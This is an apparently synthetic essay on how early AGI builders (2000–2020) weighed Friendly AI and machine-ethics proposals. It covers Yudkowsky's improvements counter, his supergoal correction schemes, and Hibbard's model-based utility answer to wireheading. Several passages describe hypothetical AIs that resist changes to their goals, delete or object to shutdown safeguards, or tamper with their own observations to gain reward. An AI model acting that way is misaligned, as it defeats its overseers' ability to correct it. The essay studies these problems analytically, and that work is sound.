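# How builders of early general AI systems judged proposals for machine ethics and safety, 2000 to 2020

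## The builders, the proposals and what counts as an engineering requirement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Between 2000 and 2020 a few small projects tried to build it, while most AI researchers worked on single problems such as playing chess or translating text. During the same period other people, few of whom were building AGI, published advice on how to make it safe or ethical. The builders adopted some of this advice, disputed some and dismissed some as impossible to act on.

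### A small field

AI researchers in the 1950s wanted to build thinking machines, but when their projects fell short, the mainstream turned to narrower work. Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 book on AGI theory, describe a "small but nontrivial set of researchers" who continued to treat intelligence as a whole. They use "general intelligence" to mean a capacity to solve problems in many environments, though not necessarily in all of them or with correct or optimal solutions. This definition matters for safety because a builder who never expected an optimal machine will be wary of warnings that assume one.

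The field took its name from a book title. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection under the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. Shane Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned some years later that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article on technology and its risks. When Goertzel and Pennachin presented the book, they distinguished AGI from ordinary AI research by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. The book appeared in 2006, and about 40 researchers attended a workshop the same year, according to Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field that Wang still updates.

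A regular conference followed. Goertzel (2007) advertised it in *ANNOUNCEMENT* on SL4, a mailing list where AGI builders and safety advocates argued. In the call for papers, *CFP*, Klein (2007) invited papers on every technique from logic to robotics and was particularly interested in concrete, reasonably complete designs. The University of Memphis hosted AGI-08 on 1–3 March 2008. The programme had 32 full-length papers, nine position statements and nine papers from a workshop on social and ethical implications. The organisers limited attendance at the following year's meeting, AGI-09, to 150.

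The organisers of the AGI-08 workshop were already complaining that outsiders' discussion of AGI's wider implications was "not always fully informed" by the technical details. The workshop included Steve Omohundro's paper on the drives that advanced AI systems would tend to share, and Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj's paper on stages of ethical development. Ronald Arkin's design for restraining lethal force in military robots appeared in the main technical programme. The workshop also included the paper introducing OpenCog, one of the field's central projects, so this split does not necessarily mean that work on ethics needed a robot architecture to enter the main programme.

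### The builders

Goertzel and Pennachin were the chief architects of Novamente, a design they developed at a private software company of the same name. OpenCog, its open-source successor, was a common platform for researchers building a general intelligence. The goal was human-level intelligence and beyond, but the first applications were simple characters in virtual worlds and experiments with a small humanoid robot.

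At Temple University in Philadelphia, Pei Wang developed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. It reasons assuming that its knowledge and computing time will always be insufficient, so experience can overturn any of its conclusions. Kristinn Thórisson and Eric Nivel led work in Iceland on AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. An AERA system starts from a small "seed" of code written by its designers, builds models of its experience, and can improve itself within limits the designers set. AERA was therefore much closer than a chess program to the self-improving machine that worried the safety writers.

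Stan Franklin's group in Memphis built LIDA, the Learning Intelligent Decision Agent, to turn psychological and neuroscientific theories into working software. Several times a second, LIDA runs a cycle in which it perceives, selects what deserves attention and acts.

Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Unlike the other builders, its researchers trained learning agents on games instead of designing a whole mind. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, left deep learning out of their survey because it offered no unified framework, though they thought it would probably play a part in later architectures. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it also had far more money than the other projects, which were still run by small teams that knew one another well. Wang, Goertzel and Franklin, for example,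 edited the first conference proceedings together.

### Architectures and goal systems

Apart from DeepMind, these builders worked on cognitive architectures, which are fixed designs for how memory, learning, reasoning and action fit together in one mind-like system. The Institute for Creative Technologies, in a definition that appears in *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025), also describes an architecture as a hypothesis that these structures will produce intelligent behaviour once filled with knowledge and skills.

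Suppose a robot tends tomatoes in a greenhouse. A sensor detects dry soil in one bed, and the reading enters the robot's working memory. The robot compares the reading with its stored procedures, selects the one for watering and starts the pump. Later it records whether the leaves recovered. The architecture fixes this cycle, but the robot's knowledge of tomatoes comes from outside the architecture.

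The goal system is the part of an AI that represents what it is trying to achieve and derives smaller goals from larger ones. In the greenhouse, "keep the plants alive" is a supergoal, a goal held for its own sake. The robot derives "water bed four" from it, and "fill the tank" from that. If rain comes in through an open roof panel, a sound goal system drops both smaller goals and keeps the supergoal. The system fails if the robot keeps trying to fill the tank after the reason for doing so is gone, or if it can rewrite the code that stores the supergoal and makes a mistake in doing so.

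Kotseruba and Tsotsos warn against confusing an architecture with the agents that run on it. Rosie, an agent built on the Soar architecture, has a perceptual system for physical sensors that Soar itself lacks. A safety rule might apply to the architecture, one agent, or something the agent has learned, and a builder needs to know which before starting work.

### Two bodies of advice

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI designed to benefit humans and to keep doing so as it improves itself. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that began in 2000 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. He announced the draft of what became *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) as the first specific proposal for designing a benevolent AI, and said the design would survive the AI's changes to its own goal-system code. He was worried about a hard takeoff, a very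 fast rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm later summarized the core idea as building what humans want into the goal system before the machine outgrows human control. They added that what humans want is difficult to specify.

Machine ethics is the academic study of how to make machines take moral considerations into account when they act, or research that aims to build "ethical machines", as *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues) describes it. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson started their programme at the turn of the century, according to *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). People in this field could pick a decision that an existing machine might face, such as whether a care robot should report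 a patient who refuses medicine, and compare the program's answer with an ethicist's. People working on Friendly AI could not make this comparison, because the system they were concerned with did not exist.

The two groups seldom cited each other, but Blake, Stahl and Fairweather criticized *Creating Friendly AI* in *Robot Ethics*, a short abstract from 2007 or later. They reasoned that an AI able to reprogram itself might pursue some of its goals by changing others. A directive such as "feel sympathetic towards humanity" would clash with the goals of an alien mind, and the AI would first discard the goals that least fitted its nature. They wanted engineers to build a machine with a nature like ours, a social being that people treat as an equal, though they conceded that this guaranteed nothing.

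The argument assumes that the machine by nature has goals of its own, apart from any its engineers gave it. In the greenhouse robot, nothing competes with the supergoal unless the design or later learning introduces it. Yudkowsky claimed that his design would withstand the kind of self-modification that Blake and colleagues thought fatal, but neither side had a system on which to test this. Even the paper by Blake and colleagues, which was an exception, cites only three works: two Singularity Institute texts and an earlier paper by Blake.

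### What an engineer can build and check

An engineering requirement is a statement of what a system must do, specific enough for someone to build the system and test that it works as stated. The international standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2018) defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need, with its constraints and conditions, in very specific and unambiguous terms. *Software Requirements*, a chapter in SWEBOK (a standard guide to software engineering), treats verifiability as essential to every requirement. Some of these documents came after the debates with the AGI builders, but the idea was available at the time.

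Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explained it with a lift. The customer's requirement R concerns the world: when somebody presses a button, the car should come to that floor. The specification S concerns only what the machine can sense or control directly, here a motor and some floor sensors. Known facts about the surroundings, E, join the two:

E, S ⊢ R

R must follow from E and S with no further knowledge of the surroundings. In Jackson's example, the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. A programmer who knows this can stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor by cutting the motor when the sensor comes on, without knowing anything about passengers.

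Engineering requirements depend on words that people can apply reliably. Jackson points out that even "flight" is ambiguous in an airline system, since it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is still a flight. "Harm" is much harder to apply reliably. NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement* lists "safe" as an unverifiable term, along with "robust" and "user-friendly". It also tells engineers to state what they need and leave out how to provide it. A builder therefore cannot reject a safety proposal merely because it lacks a design, but the proposal must state a goal that designers can work toward and testers can check.

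These points suggest five questions to ask about any piece of advice. The table applies them to Jackson's rule for lift doors, a typical slogan and a narrower rule for the greenhouse robot.

| Question | Lift doors | "The robot must be safe" | A narrower robot rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which component does it concern? | Door controller | None named | Wheel controller |
| What can an engineer observe? | Button press, lift stationary at a floor | Nothing named | Distance to the nearest person |
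| What threshold or test applies? | A response within 0.5 seconds | None | Under one metre, with a response within 0.2 seconds |
| What must then happen? | Doors begin to open | Unclear | Wheels begin to brake |
| Can the team do it at the present stage? | Yes | Nobody can tell | Yes, given a distance sensor |

The narrower rule is much easier to test but covers much less, so the robot could satisfy it perfectly and still poison the tomatoes. This difficulty is central to the argument in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that AGI needs a different kind of engineering. The designers of a toaster can picture what will happen inside it. A general system will meet situations that nobody pictured, so in Jackson's terms no one can write out E beforehand. The designers must then specify good behaviour by its consequences, for instance that an action should not harm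 humans. Such a specification can become a property of the design only if the system itself, unlike a toaster, predicts the consequences of its actions.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that engineers would have to verify what a system is trying to do, since they could not check its behaviour in every setting. This is a serious argument against requiring every safety rule to resemble the one for lift doors. Their approach is also demanding for builders, who need a system that forecasts consequences and a goal system they can inspect before they can start checking.

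### Five reasons for turning advice down

One common objection was that the advice could not be implemented because it included no component to build or test to run. A programmer who agreed with it would still not know what code to write. An adviser can answer this objection by providing a specification.

Builders also rejected advice because they thought its premises were false. Someone who expects no hard takeoff has little use for even a precise safeguard against one. Wang writes that most AGI researchers expect their work to benefit humanity, and that some widespread fears rest on misconceptions about AGI. More detailed instructions will not persuade anyone who holds that view, but evidence might.

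Some advice is impossible to follow. INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the professional body for systems engineers, warns against unachievable absolutes such as "never" and 100% reliability. Jackson gives a subtler example, in which a customer wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. The rule is easy to formalise, but no program can carry it out because ordinary lift equipment cannot identify who left. INCOSE would reject this as a requirement, because it lists feasibility among the characteristics of a good one. Still, the builder knows exactly what the customer wants and can show why it is infeasible. The adviser can then ask for less or, as with the lift, for different equipment.

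Advice can also come too early. A rule for approving changes to a supergoal is no use to a team whose program cannot change its goals. Requirements engineers can handle this by attaching a condition, so that the rule applies only once the program gains that ability. They can also follow NASA's practice of entering a best estimate and recording who must settle it and by when. Builders who call advice too early can therefore reasonably be asked when it will apply, and those who promised general intelligence in the short term should have answered sooner than most.

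Finally, advice may be meant for someone other than the builders. According to NASA's checklist, sentences beginning "The operator shall" almost never state a requirement on the product. Likewise, a call for governments to inspect AI laboratories may be clear, timely and correct, but a programmer cannot implement it in code.

Advice is non-actionable when it gives a builder nothing to implement or test at the project's current stage. Of the builders' objections, only the complaints that advice can't be implemented or comes too early are about actionability. A builder who rejects the idea of a hard takeoff, or who thinks perfect safety can't be proved, may still understand the proposal and know what acting on it would involve. Builders often raised several of these objections to the same proposal, sometimes in a single message.

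## The Singularity Institute's 2001 design guidance and Bill Hibbard's critique

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is an almost book-length document written for people who were building general AI or planned to. The Singularity Institute released it on 15 June 2001 as background to the shorter Guidelines on Friendly AI, which listed the institute's recommendations for AI projects, including features they might need in the near future. The longer document opens with warm praise from Ben Goertzel. Its advice ranges from a counter that any competent programmer could write to a definition of Friendliness that depends on an AI far more capable than any in existence.

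### Supergoals as hypotheses

An AI that treats its supergoal as correct by definition has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change it, since a new goal would look worse by the standard of the old one. Programmers make mistakes, so this could be disastrous. Yudkowsky's remedy was external reference semantics. The AI treats its current supergoals as guesses about what Friendliness is, and what its programmers tell it as evidence about whether those guesses are right, so it has a reason to welcome correction.

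Suppose the greenhouse robot gives an 80% probability to "keep every plant alive" as its true supergoal and 20% to "keep the crop healthy". Its programmer types that it should have pulled up a diseased plant. The robot puts the chance of getting this message at 10% if the first guess is right and 70% if the second is. By Bayes' theorem, it raises the probability of the second guess to 0.14 / (0.08 + 0.14), or about 64%, without anyone having to override it.

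Yudkowsky thought a project would need external reference semantics once its AI could resist changes to its supergoals, or could work out that it ought to protect them. By then the AI should also believe, probably because the programmers had told it so, that programmers usually know the correct goals. He considered the feature simple enough to add to any existing system that stores its goals as explicit statements.

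Yudkowsky did not consider them sufficient. An AI that understood its programmers very well could predict everything they might say, so hearing it would teach the AI nothing. Correcting the content of a supergoal also would not repair a fault in the structure of the goal system. Yudkowsky therefore added shaper/anchor semantics, through which the AI learns the reasons behind its programmers' moral judgements. Alex_Altair's wiki summary of *Creating Friendly AI* gives a belief in moral equality as an example of such a reason, and a sense of moral symmetry as a deeper one. An AI that knew these reasons could guess how its programmers would answer a new question and notice where they had gone wrong.

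Causal validity semantics went further by having the AI model the process that created it, including its programmers and their errors, so that it could recognise part of its own design as a mistake. Training would start with simple errors. For example, a programmer types "You have been Fierndly", then corrects the spelling and explains that a finger slipped, and the AI learns to distinguish what the programmer meant from what the programmer typed. Later lessons would cover decisions based on false beliefs about physical facts, and eventually the rules by which the programmers reason. Yudkowsky thought that nobody could implement this in an AI that did not know about its own source code and where the code had come from.

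### One step in advance

Yudkowsky's advice for commercial projects was meant for teams that seriously believed their AI might eventually surpass humans. He advised them to add each structural feature "one step in advance", meaning one stage of development before the AI would need it to keep growing under its programmers' guidance. For the content of Friendliness, he proposed a 90/10 policy, under which a company implements the 10% of the content that provides 90% of the functionality.

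The institute intended to build a self-improving AI of its own, and Yudkowsky held it to a higher standard. It would work two or more steps ahead and also pursue the last 10% of functionality, which takes 90% of the effort. He accepted that a company might not want so cautious a system, such as a data-mining program that argues with the chief executive about layoffs in case they turn out to be unFriendly.

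Yudkowsky thought that no commercial system of April 2001 was likely to threaten humanity, but he wanted companies to make their current designs forward-compatible, with room for later safeguards. He advised programmers to store goals as explicit statements under one goal system, because they could always turn these into independent drives later, while the reverse would be much harder.

These rules partly answer the complaint that safety advice comes too early, because Yudkowsky attached a condition to each feature. But a team also needs a way to tell when the condition holds. For example, causal validity semantics become necessary when the AI can form the concept of a philosophical crisis and such a crisis would do harm. It is hard to see how a programmer could test whether an AI was one stage short of this.

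The institute hoped to help with such judgements by hiring a "Friendship Evangelist", once it had the money, to advise other projects. The Evangelist would see all the institute's research on Friendliness but would not work on its AI, and so could sign other companies' non-disclosure agreements. Yudkowsky, the institute's only expert at the time, could not sign them because he expected to lead its AI project. He wanted any team in the middle of a hard takeoff to call the Evangelist, and he wanted the Evangelist to tell nobody else, not even him.

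### The improvements counter

The most concrete advice was a safeguard for programs that improve themselves. Yudkowsky had in mind a primitive system like Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering new rules of thumb. He found it disturbing that when Lenat first switched Eurisko on, the only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had at least seriously considered the remote possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and some of them later wrote a paper to rule it out.

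The counter goes up by one whenever the program creates or improves a heuristic, successfully adjusts a parameter or makes a discovery. Suppose the program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day. In the first version, the system pages the programmers, saves its state and shuts down if it makes 50,000 improvements within 24 hours. It checks the total after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour.

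A more general version drops the time limit and counts only improvements that no programmer has validated. At the end of a normal day, a programmer presses a button to confirm that the system still looks all right. The programmers can also take two weeks off, since 14 normal days produce only 14,000 improvements.

Yudkowsky thought an immediate shutdown was too drastic. He suggested three thresholds for an AI of intermediate maturity, one that can represent a goal of slowing down but is not yet aware of all its own code. At 50,000 unvalidated improvements, the system gets a subgoal to stop improving itself. Automatic learning may still raise the count, and at 51,000 the system gets another subgoal to save and shut down. At 51,050 an emergency routine shuts it down even if it has ignored both subgoals. For simpler systems, he also suggested alerting the programmers at 10,000, which would be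 easy to include here.

Now suppose that daily improvements double from 1,000 and nobody validates any of them.

| Day | Improvements that day | Unvalidated total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 2,000 | 3,000 | None |
| 3 | 4,000 | 7,000 | None |
| 4 | 8,000 | 15,000 | Alert at 10,000 |
| 5 | 16,000 | 31,000 | None |
| 6 | 32,000 | 63,000 if nothing intervenes | Self-improvement stops at 50,000 |

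The total would reach 63,000 by the end of day 6, so the safeguard would take effect that day. If the day's improvements came at an even rate, the count would reach 50,000 after 14 hours and 15 minutes. A system that ignored the first subgoal and continued at the same rate would reach 51,000 another 45 minutes later, and the emergency shutdown would follow in just over two minutes. The programmers would have received their alert more than two days earlier. The first version, with its 24-hour window, would take effect almost a day later than this one, after about 99,000 improvements, and a steady 40,000 a day would never trigger it.

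An engineer can build this and test it, for example by feeding in 50,000 dummy improvements and seeing whether the system stops. Yudkowsky called it "a relatively mundane programming problem" and wanted it in every self-improving system, whether or not the makers were aiming at general intelligence. It would also suit a team that only wanted to keep its program from changing beyond recognition overnight.

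The counter treats all improvements equally, whatever their size. Ten changes that each doubled a program's ability would make it about a thousand times more capable but move the counter only from 0 to 10. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the counter would miss a hard takeoff in which improvements became better but not more numerous. It would also miss an AI that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. A programmer who pressed the button every evening without looking could also keep the count low throughout a takeoff.

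A more capable AI might innocently delete the counter, believing it was a bug, or notice that something had switched off its self-improvement and object. Yudkowsky argued that beyond this point the AI must itself see slowing down as desirable. In his illustration, a further increment of growth is normally worth +1,000 to the AI, but −100 past the first threshold and −10,000 past the second. The AI would accept these values because it believed that it was fallible and that too much growth without guidance might make it unFriendly. The safeguard then depends on the same goal system whose failure it is meant to catch, and testing it with dummy improvements can no longer establish whether it works.

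### A definition with nothing to count

*Creating Friendly AI* has no comparable test for Friendliness itself. Yudkowsky began with behaviour that a person would roughly call friendly, and offered a short summary, meant for human readers and not for a young AI: "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". Alex_Altair reports that the full definition describes a process in which the AI absorbs its programmers' moral reasoning, removes circular logic and accidental influences from it, and converges on "normative altruism". Various injunctions reduce the chance of catastrophe along the way.

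Yudkowsky had good reason to avoid a list of rules, because programmers would struggle to foresee every situation and may also be wrong about morality. He imagined a planet where two factions fight over which side of the road cars should use. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller finds out which side is safer and sends the cars there. A fixed rule would preserve the programmers' error if their faction favored the less safe side.

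The example works because people can count accidents. Yudkowsky admitted that he had invented it because he knew of no interesting real dispute that people had argued entirely in such terms. A tester would have no similar quantity to count when checking whether an AI had converged on normative altruism.

### Hibbard's objections and Yudkowsky's admission

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who worked mainly on visualising data, raised this problem in May 2003. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) was sent to SL4 and to a mailing list on AGI. He also put his objections on his website as *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), where he later added links to the debate that followed. He went through the numbered recommendations in the Guidelines and picked out words that lacked a rigorous standard, including "valid" and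 "good" in the fourth recommendation and "mistaken" in the seventh. He found no adequate definitions in *Creating Friendly AI* either, so the programmers, or the AI itself, would have to decide what the words meant.

Hibbard objected that only a superintelligence could apply the definition of Friendliness. As he read it, the AI had to know most humans well enough to separate what all people share from what varies among them and what belongs to one personality. An AI would need values to guide its learning long before it could do this, and Yudkowsky had left those early values to the programmers.

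Hibbard considered these gaps politically dangerous. He expected corporations and governments to own the most powerful machines, and thought they could interpret an undefined word to serve their pursuit of profit or military power. He wanted a public movement to demand regulation and a government agency to monitor AI development. Yudkowsky had expected any regulations from Congress to be unworkable, and had relied on the most advanced projects to attract the researchers best able to handle Friendliness. Hibbard thought history showed that trusting individuals' good intentions was dangerous.

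Yudkowsky (2003) replied the same night in *Re*. He accepted the point about undefined words and called his theory "confessedly incomplete". He wrote that a finished theory would refer only to things that physically exist, sensory information available to the AI, and computations it knows how to perform. This is close to what Jackson asked of a specification for a lift. Yudkowsky also agreed that the theory needed a specification of how to teach the AI, and said he was working on the missing parts.

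In discussing regulation, he admitted that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher understood the subject deeply enough "to have written the same guidelines from scratch". He could imagine rules so simple that anyone could follow them safely, but he could not write them and was not sure they were possible.

This was a serious concession for a guidance document. A requirement normally lets people do a job without working out the reasons for it, as Jackson's programmer could stop the lift without knowing anything about passengers. If Yudkowsky was right, safety advice could not yet work this way, because builders could follow the guidelines and still fail if they lacked the necessary understanding, and would not need the guidelines if they had it. However, the admission concerned the safety of a whole project, so it did not weaken the case for the improvements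 counter, which Yudkowsky had only ever called a makeshift safeguard.

Yudkowsky conceded nothing on regulation itself. He rejected all six assumptions he saw behind Hibbard's proposals, including that AIs are tools which amplify their users' goals, that everyone's AI will improve gradually at about the same rate, and that government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. He mainly feared people who would destroy the world by accident. He thought that someone who opposed Friendly AI could not be forced to create it, and he had little hope even for people who were "vaguely interested and casually agreeable".

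His argument is strong against an agency that certifies goal systems, because inspectors cannot check for a property that nobody knows how to specify. It is weaker against simpler rules, such as requiring a self-improving system to have an improvements counter, because an inspector could check for one.

Goertzel suggested that the disagreement was really about the speed of takeoff, and Hibbard (2003), in *RE*, addressed this later in May. He thought that the first intelligent machines might be decades away and that the singularity would come years or decades after them, so the public would have time to react. Designers would then have to satisfy regulators that their systems were safe, as the makers of other dangerous products do. Projects that refused would have to hide their computers and staff, which would slow them down. He also thought that regulation, his main proposal, would be counterproductive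 until some project achieved a breakthrough, so by his own account it gave AGI builders nothing to do in 2003.

### Reinforcement by human happiness

Hibbard (2001) also proposed a design of his own, in *Super-intelligent Machines*. He rejected laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine could look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions that would guide their learning. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as a source of reward and punishment. The more intelligent machines would learn whatever behaviour made people happy, and would also learn to predict people's future happiness.

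He warned against reducing this to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He preferred the model of a mother who values each of her children and gives her attention where it is needed.

As an engineering requirement, Hibbard's proposal was much better than normative altruism because it specified a component, the recogniser, and what the component would observe. A tester could measure how often the recogniser agreed with human judges. In the 2003 debate, Hibbard argued that existing or near-future machine learning could handle the recognition, whereas an AI would not understand words such as "altruism" until it had already learned a great deal.

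In a draft book chapter circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, and that such pictures would certainly not fool it. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re*, answered that the machine would be maximising whatever its recogniser classed as a smile, so by its own standards it would not be making a mistake. At first the machine could not make molecular smiley faces, so no trainer would teach it that they do not count. Once it could make them, their number would outweigh the frowns of all the people who objected.

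This argument applies even if the recogniser agrees with human judges on every picture in the test set, because the design could still fail on objects that nobody had thought to include. Engineers could test Hibbard's requirement, but a pass would not have shown that the machine was pursuing human happiness.

In the 2006 exchange, Hibbard said that he had "moved beyond" hard-wired recognition and pointed to a design from 2004. In that design, one set of processes would continually learn to recognise humans and their happiness, and the humans already recognised would confirm or correct the results. Another set would learn how to behave. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, since the new design also learned from examples and did not address the problem he had described. He offered to add a footnote saying that Hibbard no longer considered the old passage representative. He also said that he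 himself no longer espoused the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI*.

### Collective volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) had already replaced his account of what Friendliness is, presenting the change as an update to that part of the theory. In the new account, a very powerful optimising process, which need not be a conscious mind, would work out what humanity would collectively want and be guided by the answer.

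Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, considered collective volition an improvement because it no longer relied on words such as "valid" and "good". He still found no account of the values that would guide the system while it was learning to make such predictions. He also doubted that the predictions would converge. If they did not, the process would decide against creating superintelligent minds, but other groups could still create them.

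The smiley-face objection still annoyed Hibbard. He noticed that Yudkowsky's new system was supposed to recognise human screams, and asked why other systems could not then recognise human happiness. This alleged inconsistency does not answer the objection, which would apply even to a machine that recognised emotions well but was rewarded for something slightly different. Hibbard also used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue against the institute's plan to prove that an AI's goal would never change. This argument was also weak, because the theorem shows that some true statements cannot be proved within a given system, but does not show that the institute's claim is one of them.

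Hibbard supported his political argument with the case of George Davida, a computer scientist who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. According to Hibbard, the US government threatened Davida with prison if he continued or publicised the work. Hibbard expected the government to treat any small group that came close to true AI the same way. A theory of Friendliness that told its followers to stay out of politics would then have no effect on what the government built.

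### Utility in a learned model of the world

By 2012 Hibbard had accepted a more general criticism of machines that learn from reward, and had published a way to avoid part of it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard 2011), published in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* in 2012, began with a problem that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had described. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations. If the agent's reward is part of what it observes, it can use the box to give itself the maximum reward. For example, a greenhouse robot whose reward depends on seeing green leaves could tape a picture of a healthy tomato plant over its camera. Researchers call this wireheading, after rats that neglected their food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through a wire.

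Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that a delusion box exists, and let r be its average reward without one, out of a maximum of 1. Using the box is worth at least P, and leaving it alone is worth at most rP + (1 − P), so the agent is certain to prefer the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 0.83 if r is 0.8. The agent can bring P arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring its surroundings.

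Hibbard's solution was to base utility, the number that the agent tries to maximise, on the agent's model of the world. The agent first learns the model from its experience and then calculates utility from what the model implies about the state of things:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) × u(h, z), summed over every z

Here h is the history of the agent's actions and observations. The model q₀ is the program that best explains this history, with a preference for short programs. Each z is one possible course of events inside the model. The agent multiplies the probability of each course by how good it would be and adds the results.

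Suppose the greenhouse robot values living plants at 1 and dead plants at 0. If its history makes it 90% likely that the plants are alive, the utility is 0.9. Taping a picture over the camera does not raise this figure, because the history includes the taping and the model predicts that the robot will now see green leaves whether or not the plants survive. The robot also expects to look after the plants less well if it cannot see them, so it has a reason to leave the camera alone.

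Hibbard used two artificial worlds to show this. In the simpler one, a variable keeps the same value, true or false, for four time steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it predicts the value correctly. If it keeps observing the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, so it averages 3.5/4, or 0.875. If it uses the delusion box to overwrite its observations, it can only guess and its average falls to 0.5, so it has no reason to use the box.

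Hibbard acknowledged that two examples do not prove that a broad class of agents will behave this way. The argument also fails in a perfectly predictable world, where an agent that has learned the model gains nothing from further observation. Available methods needed far too much computing power for real-world agents. A similar idea held up later, when *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concluded that an agent has no incentive to deceive itself if its utility depends only on the inner state of the world. Hibbard told the authors privately that his utility functions were different in spirit.

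A harder problem is that designers must specify what matters before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's example was a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find matches for "John Smith" and "healthy" in its model, and it may find none. It could presumably also find the wrong ones. An agent that matched "happy person" to a drawing of a smile would have no incentive to falsify its observations, but it might still fill the galaxy with drawings. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) accepted that errors in the model cause errors in the utility function, and recommended that agents update both as they gain experience and computing power.

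The 2012 paper also includes a proof that an agent will not choose to change its utility function, assuming that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program and that the agent modifies itself only for a definite gain. This is reassuring if the designers got the function right, but the agent has just as much reason to keep a wrong one. Yudkowsky had designed external reference semantics to prevent that problem.

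### Learning what people value

In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a paper for the AGI-12 conference, Hibbard tried to have the AI learn human values instead of relying on people to specify them. He argued that people cannot accurately write down their own values, much as linguists had failed to write rules that translated well. Translation programs improved when they learned statistically from real language, and perhaps an AI could learn values in a similar way. But an AI must be powerful to learn human values, and it is unsafe at that level of power until it has learned them.

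Hibbard divided the work between two agents. The first would observe people and report a model of the world that included each person's values, without taking any other action. The second would act in the world, and would judge possible futures by asking the modelled people to rate them from 0 to 1. He noticed that the second agent could earn high ratings by changing people until almost anything pleased them. He therefore had it use the values people held when the designers created it, though he thought it should probably relearn them from time to time. He also gave more weight to gains for people who were badly off.

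This design was far more exact than the Guidelines, but no team could have built it. The first agent could learn about people safely only if many other AIs, each safe and of human-level ability, talked to them on its behalf, so a team would have to solve much of the safety problem before it could start. Hibbard offered no proof that the second agent would avoid every unintended behaviour. The Singularity Institute nevertheless gave the paper its prize for the best AGI safety paper at the conference, as Hibbard (2019) recalled in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*. He conceded there that the agent was not practically computable and that the extra weight for dissatisfied people was "a hack".

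In the same year, Hibbard faced the same criticism he had made in 2003. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, debated with him over three months in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012). Hibbard argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn what humans value. Muehlhauser agreed that it could learn human values, but said this gave it no motive to act on them. He later asked how anyone could specify "learn human values and maximize their satisfaction". He asked whether "human" covered people with heavily augmented minds, and whether "values" meant what the brain's reward system encodes or what people would want after reflection.

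Hibbard then defended the narrower claim that an AI combining people's values in any of a broad range of ways would avoid causing human extinction, because every reasonable person gives extinction the lowest possible value. Muehlhauser objected that most people think some fates are worse than death, and that many think human extinction would be better than the status quo, at least if it caused little suffering. Hibbard changed his description of extinction's value from "maximally negative" to "nearly maximal negative" and withdrew the word "broad". His claim plausibly describes what most people want, but it helps only if the AI has already learned their values correctly, and Muehlhauser doubted that anyone knew how to make that happen. Earlier in the debate, Hibbard had said that he had no proof of a solution and had attributed the disagreement to different intuitions.

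Hibbard was still more worried that AI would serve a rich and powerful minority. Muehlhauser shared this concern but was just as worried about well-meaning builders who did not take unintended consequences seriously. He suggested persuading a few key AGI researchers that safety was important, which might delay crucial insights by years or decades. Hibbard thought that nobody could slow AI down, because so many businesses, armies and governments wanted it, and that the effort would do more good elsewhere.

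In 2019 Hibbard was still calling for mandatory standards. He thought the most important was a requirement that developers disclose how their AI systems work and what people use them for. A company could do much of this without first settling what "human values" means.

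## Novamente and OpenCog: Ben Goertzel's attempt to use the guidance and his rejection of proof

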